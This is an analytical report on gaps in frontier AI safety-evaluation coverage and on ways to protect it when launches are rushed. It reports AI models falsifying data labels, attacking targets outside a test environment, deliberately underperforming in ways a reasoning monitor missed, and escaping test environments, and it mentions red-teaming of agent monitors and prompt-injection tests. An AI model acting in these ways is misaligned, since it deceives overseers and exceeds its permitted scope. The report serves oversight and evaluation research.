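Two system cards can list the same test even if the team did more work on it for one model than for the other. In OpenAI's cyber range test, a model attacks a simulated network. OpenAI ran GPT-5 through five scenarios with 30 trials each, and later ran GPT-5.2 through nine scenarios with 16 trials each. OpenAI thus tested a wider range of attacks but each one less often, and the total number of trials fell from 150 to 144.

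A model that succeeds at a scenario once in 30 attempts on average has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, but only a 42 per cent chance in 16. OpenAI had already seen the number of attempts affect a result with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which failed one scenario in all 16 attempts before its release, then succeeded once when given 30. GPT-5.2 failed three scenarios, including one that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, and more attempts might have changed a failure into a pass.

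External cyber testing became more thorough over the same period. When Pattern Labs tested GPT-5, it allowed 50 turns per challenge. The firm, by then renamed Irregular, allowed 1,000 for GPT-5.2, the December release, which gave the model far more chance to recover if it got stuck early.

Apollo's testing narrowed between GPT-5 and Astra. Apollo tested GPT-5 with 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments. It had only three days with Astra, which left time for six environments, although it may not have counted environments in the same way. It could still find a rare fault in one of the six, where it ran the model 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing this at all.

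The elicitation methods are harder to compare. OpenAI said its methods for GPT-5 included scaffolding, prompting and extra training, for example to create a helpful-only model. For GPT-5.2, it mentioned only scaffolding and prompting. OpenAI may just have shortened the description, and it still had a helpful-only version of Astra for SecureBio the following year.

GPT-5.2 refused many questions in the test of tacit laboratory knowledge. Its reported score was below the 80 per cent expert baseline, but it scored 83 per cent if OpenAI counted refusals as correct. As with Astra, extra training to produce a version that does not refuse would have given a clearer result.

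OpenAI also acknowledged that both of GPT-5.2's prompt injection tests came from data it had used in training, so they cannot measure how the model would handle a new kind of attack. For GPT-5, two outside groups had spent two weeks looking for such attacks on ChatGPT and reported 47 findings, 10 of which OpenAI considered notable. Both system cards list prompt injection as a tested risk, but GPT-5's outside testers could find weaknesses that OpenAI had not thought of.

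### Shortfalls that companies admit

The clearest gap OpenAI admits in the GPT-5.2 card is in CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the others to its own infrastructure. GPT-5.2 scored 11 percentage points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on those 34. The six missing challenges are 15 per cent of the test, so the full test could have given a noticeably different score.

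More engineering time might have solved the problem, but OpenAI does not mention staffing. It had also left out part of a test before the "code red", when it ran GPT-5 on only the 477 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it had validated on its own systems. Small gaps like these seem to be ordinary in its testing.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 before it had fully explained the result of a jailbreak test, although the test itself counts as complete. The faster version of the model resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. OpenAI traced some of the failures to grading mistakes and thought the rest were a real decline in one category, which it said it would investigate for future updates.

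UK AISI could not complete its agentic monitoring tests of Astra. It also put the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and UK AISI did not know how much this had affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that follow-up experiments were still under way when Astra was released. Those experiments matter because a model that attacks only targets it knows to be fake is less dangerous than one that would attack real ones.

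Anthropic was more direct about being rushed. It said it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug test software "under time pressure", but it did not say that it had skipped a test as a result.

### Missing cards and late results

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power on each answer by running several lines of reasoning in parallel. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and his co-authors argue that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card and, as far as they know, without any safety evaluations. They believe the same happened with GPT-5.2 Pro, and they later added that Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

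A missing card does not prove that nobody tested the model. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking at the same time, and a Pro version may need few tests of its own if it is the same model with more computing power. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-5 Pro, treating most of the standard version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's.

But OpenAI made an exception for biology, where it tested GPT-5 Pro separately because parallel computing can raise scores and the model was close to the High threshold. In December it described GPT-5.2 as still "on the cusp" of that threshold, so the same reasoning applied. Yet the GPT-5.2 card has no separate biology results for a Pro version, though OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing them. Of the differences between the two cards, this is the hardest to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because OpenAI had itself explained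 why the check was useful.

Companies have also published model cards late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until April. The people who approved the release may still have seen the evaluation results before approving it.

OpenAI added a chapter to the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the first release and more than four after the second. The chapters report how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. On average, GPT-5.2's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's, and OpenAI found what appeared to be real cases of deliberate underperformance that the monitor missed. However, one of the two sets of tests comes from a 2026 paper, so OpenAI probably could not have planned to use it in 2025. The results came late for anyone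 who had already relied on the models, but they do not show that OpenAI missed a planned check on either one.

A test that ends before release can still be too late to prevent some harms. METR said that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access, because OpenAI's own use of the model could have caused the harm.

### Anthropic's halted cyber evaluations

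After models escaped from test environments, Anthropic decided that external cyber evaluations were unsafe and halted them in July 2026. It has since resumed them. The evaluators had not moved to a launch, and they may have had plenty of time to run the tests.

Coverage fell if Anthropic released a model during the halt without the cyber evaluations it had planned, even though it had a good reason to stop them. If it waited to release the model, or if the evaluators had already finished with it, the halt delayed work but left no gap in coverage.

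OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new safeguards, which could have had a similar effect. It applied its monitoring rules to evaluations too, so testers may have had to wait for compliant systems. In both cases, someone who saw only that a cyber result was missing shortly before a launch could easily blame the launch.

### Why a longer card can describe less complete testing

Astra's card, including the appendices that OpenAI added later, is about twice as long as GPT-5's. Some of the extra length comes from new tests, such as those for unauthorised contact between AI agents. But a card also gets longer when a company explains its results in more detail. GPT-5's card, for example, describes at length how the model solved a single hacking challenge, including the steps of the attack. That description made the card longer without adding any testing.

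Cards can also grow after the release. OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card on 22 September for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another a week later for a product that uses Astra. A reader who measured the card in October would have counted material that did not exist when OpenAI decided to release Astra. The card also includes results, published one last time, for two biology tests that OpenAI was retiring. This is good practice because readers can see what OpenAI removed, but it makes the list of tests longer than the set OpenAI intends to keep using.

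A more capable model needs more tests. Astra's evaluators, for example, had to examine cybersecurity dangers that hardly arose with GPT-5. Suppose a company plans 20 checks for one model and completes them all, then plans 60 for a much more capable successor and completes 40. The second model's system card lists twice as many tests, but coverage has fallen from 100 to 67 per cent.

A company's statement that it ran all its safety evaluations does not show whether it has reduced them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model went through the company's "full suite" of safety evaluations before release. That would still be true if OpenAI had removed a test from the suite the week before.

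### A comparison that could isolate diversion

To find out whether moving staff reduces coverage, an investigator would compare launches that had staff transfers with launches that didn't. The models would need to have improved on their predecessors by about the same amount, since an update and a new flagship need different amounts of testing. For each launch, the investigator would also need an evaluation plan dated before anyone knew about the transfers.

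This comparison alone would not be enough, because a company is likely to transfer staff when it is already in a hurry, and a rushed launch might have had lower coverage even if everyone had stayed. The investigator could account for this by also examining a domain that kept its staff, much as the figures from the FDA's device centre allow a comparison between divisions. In the invented example below, the company moves only biology specialists.

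| Domain | Coverage without transfers | Coverage with transfers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Cybersecurity | 92% | 87% | −5 points |

The 5-point fall in cybersecurity is an estimate of what the hurry did by itself. The estimated effect of moving the biologists is the rest of the fall in biology:

−30 − (−5) = −25 percentage points

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the hurry would have affected both domains equally. If biology tests take longer to set up, a short deadline may hurt them more, and the estimate will exaggerate the effect of the transfers. It will understate the effect if cyber staff leave their own tests to help with biology, because coverage then falls in both domains. Managers may also, as at the FDA, transfer people whose work can wait, which would make transfers look less harmful.

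The investigator would need many launches. Suppose each launch has four biology checks, and each check has a 90 per cent chance of completion without a transfer and a 65 per cent chance with one. Even a simple comparison would need about ten launches of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the average pace of the 12 launches that David Robinson oversaw at OpenAI, 20 launches would take almost six years. The investigator would probably need more than 20, because several checks tend to be missed together when a specialist leaves. Companies could reach an answer sooner by pooling their records, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a completed check.

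GPT-5.2 is the closest case to a launch with known staff transfers, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the "code red" moved any evaluators, and no plan from before the memo is public. GPT-5 is a poor comparison because it was a larger step forward. GPT-5.1, which came between the two, would be a closer match. If OpenAI had already dropped the long-form biology questions by GPT-5.1, the memo could not explain their absence from the GPT-5.2 card.

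## Ways to keep evaluation coverage when a launch is urgent

An AI company can make it less likely that moving evaluators to an urgent launch will reduce coverage, although outsiders can't yet measure how much is lost. It can make evaluators harder to reassign, hold a release until they finish certain checks, leave less work for the last few weeks before launch, or publish which checks they did not finish. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other fields or from simple arithmetic.

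### Keeping people on the plan

The most direct remedy is a rule that nobody may take an evaluator off planned work without a named executive's written approval. The rule is little burden in a quiet month, but in an emergency it delays a product team somewhat and sometimes leaves it without the help it asked for.

How well the rule works depends on who signs. An executive who is also responsible for the launch has a reason to approve moving staff to it. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) suggests a way to avoid this conflict. It presumes that a large company has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the senior executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. That executive would be a good choice to approve staff moves. Mia Glaese oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, so she would face the conflict if she had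 to sign.

The rule also has to cover new tasks, because an evaluator can spend two weeks answering questions about a launch without changing teams. The FDA's diagnostics reviewers were diverted in this way when they received the urgent files. A weekly count of the hours each evaluator spends on the plan would reveal such diversions. An executive might still approve every request, but each approval would leave a dated record of who moved and why, which outsiders now lack.

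A trained substitute lets a check continue while its usual evaluator is away. In the earlier example, teaching a new biology specialist took 60 hours of an experienced colleague's time, as much as one evaluation takes. If a substitute needs as much teaching, the company recovers those hours the first time the substitute fully covers a specialist's two-week absence.

At least one substitute for the biology specialists should work somewhere the same emergency won't affect, such as a university or an external evaluator. The two specialists could also teach each other their tests, which would help if one of them left, but the launch in the example took both. The substitute also needs to run the test now and then, since a person trained on last year's version may struggle with this year's.

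Spare capacity is the most expensive of these options. The two specialists have 240 hours in a four-week plan, and the diversion takes 120. They could be sure of finishing their plan if they scheduled two evaluations instead of four, but the company would then lose as much testing as it would to the diversion, even if no diversion happened. Hiring a third specialist works better. Three people have 360 hours, and if two of them leave for two weeks, the remaining 240 hours are enough for all four evaluations.

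In a normal month, the third specialist could build tests for the next model. Each emergency would then take time away from that early work, which is how Repenning's cycle begins. Managers will also look first to a specialist with no deadline when they need to borrow someone, so the spare capacity probably won't last long unless reassignments require approval.

### Minimum testing periods

Companies that sign the EU code commit to giving evaluation teams time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company could allow ten days without breaking a fixed limit, but it would have to argue that ten were enough.

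The code's wording on staff is even looser. It requires "adequate staffing", along with adequate computing budgets and engineering support, but gives no number of people or hours. Management must oversee whether the people responsible for risk get appropriate resources, including staff. The company may accept external evaluators' own assurance that they have enough people.

The experts who led the drafting of the code call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and describe its safety chapter as one way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign the code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

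According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), external evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using basic prompts, existing tools and public benchmarks. They rarely have time to design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or repeat a test that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do all of these things and repeat tests enough times to get firmer statistics.

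The paper relies on published reports and expert discussions, and does not measure how many dangers testers find in each testing period. But its conclusions are plausible and agree with what METR and Apollo reported about their own short tests. It also shows that short testing periods are not unique to OpenAI, since external evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer evaluation periods also have drawbacks. Company staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change so much during testing that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Where a company can't offer more time, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators deeper access to the model as a partial substitute. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words need fewer repeated runs to estimate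 how it behaves.

A minimum period does not by itself protect coverage from staff moves. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours. In the example, the company could allow the full 20 business days and still finish only half of its biology evaluations, because both specialists were away for ten of those days. In places the paper describes the 20 days as a requirement of the code, but the code's wording is weaker than that.

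A more direct solution is to hold the release until the listed checks are done. The specialists would return after two weeks and need two more to finish, so the release would be two weeks late. Anyone who wanted to borrow them would have to accept that delay.

Managers can still get around the rule by shortening the list, granting waivers or accepting a check when only half the planned work is done. The list should therefore give a date and a minimum depth for each check, and the company should publish every waiver with its reason. Even then, executives under pressure may change the rule itself, as companies have done with their safety frameworks.

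### Doing more of the work earlier

Evaluators can do some of their work before the final model exists. Suppose again that each biology evaluation includes 20 hours of preparation and 40 hours of testing. If the specialists prepare all four evaluations before the last four weeks begin, they need 160 hours in those weeks instead of 240. After the diversion they have 120 hours, enough for three evaluations instead of two. The total work is the same, so the company also has to protect the specialists' time in the earlier weeks.

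Testing during training can also give an early warning. Under the EU code, companies run tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access to the model. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company makes its assessment broader or deeper. For example, a team that learns in March that a model is unusually good at virology can book specialists for May before other teams request them.

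Early tests can't replace the final ones, because a later checkpoint may be more capable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing earlier would help but wouldn't solve the underlying problem of containing a model much smarter than its testers.

A company can save more hours by reusing earlier results. The EU code lets it keep parts of a previous assessment that are "still appropriate", and skip more if the new model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment appears not to qualify as a reference for the next one. This matters because ten small increases in ability, each too minor to need new tests, could add up to a large one.

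One weakness in these conditions is that a model already on sale before the code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never had a full assessment. The company must still have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. New frontier models usually outscore models that old, so this route probably matters more for smaller products.

Automation saves the most time on tests with clear answers, such as whether a program runs. It is riskier when a model has to judge another model's behaviour, and riskier still when the tested model helps to run its own tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. A company can instead use an older model that it has already assessed, but the older model may miss tricks the newer one has learned.

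People can check the automated judge by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it graded, but this is slow if its mistakes are rare. Suppose a model grades 1,000 transcripts and wrongly clears five that show dangerous behaviour. A person who rereads 100 of the transcripts has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean rereading about 450, which at ten minutes each would take 75 hours, longer than a biology evaluation takes in the example.

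Automatic monitors have also failed when people attacked them. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which one of its employees looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These systems do not grade evaluations, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that companies should set aside some of the hours automation saves to test the automation itself.

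### Publishing what is missing

A company that still falls short on coverage can at least disclose the gaps. Internal auditors have to tell their board when a lack of resources affects what they can cover, and an AI company could publish a similar statement with each system card. The team in the example could fit its whole disclosure in a small table.

| Domain | Checks planned | Finished before release | Hours planned | Hours worked | Reason for the gap |
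|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | 2 | 240 | 120 | both specialists spent two weeks on a product launch |
| All others | 16 | 16 | 960 | 960 | none |

The table is of little use to attackers because it does not describe the tests. Preparing it takes someone a few hours if the company already keeps a dated plan and records its evaluators' hours. Like a clinical trial register, it would reveal changes to a plan more than prevent them.

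A company that expects readers to judge it by its completion rate may plan fewer checks. Readers could notice this by comparing the plan with the previous model's. Companies may also worry that an admitted gap will count as a violation of their safety framework. Lawmakers could reduce that worry by setting lower penalties for gaps that companies disclose promptly.

Under the EU code, companies normally send the AI Office their report, including its account of evaluators' resources, by the time they release the model. But the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. Until then, an interim report needs to give only the reasons for the release and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The company must still finish its assessment before release, but the office might not learn how much time and staff the evaluators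 had until three weeks afterward. Companies publish only summaries of their reports, and only when these are needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see plans that are never made public. The companies have since kept the pledge to different degrees.

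Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

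With that access, METR could probably compare the evaluations Anthropic planned with the ones it finished, and ask staff about any gaps. The reported terms don't require METR to do this for each release. But METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In a May 2026 review of one section of a risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. Its criticisms included the sample size and wording of a staff survey, weaknesses that a completion rate would not have revealed.

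The embedded team has only six people, so it can leave gaps in coverage too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. The team should publish a list of what it did not review.

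Access also varies between evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. It would need that approval even to report that Anthropic had left half of its biology evaluations unfinished, a gap that SecureBio's specialists would be the most likely to understand. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

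OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.
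- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

Transluce's work is the most relevant, although "coverage" there probably means the range of behaviours tested. A set of tests can be designed to cover a wide range, yet staff may leave some of them unfinished. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions. That would be a good opportunity to ask what OpenAI does when a result is missing.

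Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, a disclosure that system cards usually lack. But it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff moves often leave no written record, so this restriction could keep Apollo from publishing the evidence needed to investigate staff diversion. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least report the refusal.

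Mowshowitz argues that these arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge because they are short pilots with limited access to staff and no access to internal chat. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. His criticism is fair on coverage, since an evaluator with a narrow brief has no reason to ask who was moved off a biology test.

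Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator that their team lost people before a launch.

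Money can also affect evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another embedded evaluator, for its work, and that the two companies already have a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

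These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end or narrow them when a launch becomes urgent. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, which should be harder to avoid. An auditor with the original plan, the test logs and the staff rotas could trace a missing check to a particular staff move, but one who has only a vaguely worded framework to check against might find no violation.

### Obsolete tests and delayed models

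A fixed list of checks may require evaluators to spend hours on saturated tests. If two of a team's 20 evaluations no longer measure anything, running the full list wastes 120 hours, the same number that were diverted in the example.

A plan that lists threats as well as tests avoids most of this waste, because evaluators can replace a test and still cover the threat. They should make most replacements between launches, since during a launch someone could call a test obsolete just to save two weeks.

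Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts have not yet agreed from those where companies fail to carry out an agreed practice. This distinction helps decide how flexible a rule should be. Experts may disagree about which virology test is best, so a rule on that choice should leave room for judgement. Rules about keeping a dated plan or recording who approved a staff move need much less flexibility.

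Fixed rules can also delay useful models. During a two-week delay, users go without a better model, and a rival may release a less thoroughly tested one. But customers waited that long when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and a delay is easier to justify for a model that may have a dangerous new ability than for a small update. The EU code allows for this difference by setting conditions for lighter assessments.

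If a safety check isn't finished by launch, a company can assume that the model would have failed it and release the model with the safeguards it would use at the higher risk level. It can then relax them if the finished check is reassuring. The model would refuse some biologists' legitimate questions for a few weeks, but everyone else could use it on time. This works only if the company already has tested safeguards that are strong enough for the higher level, so if the unfinished check was the test of those safeguards, the release has to wait.
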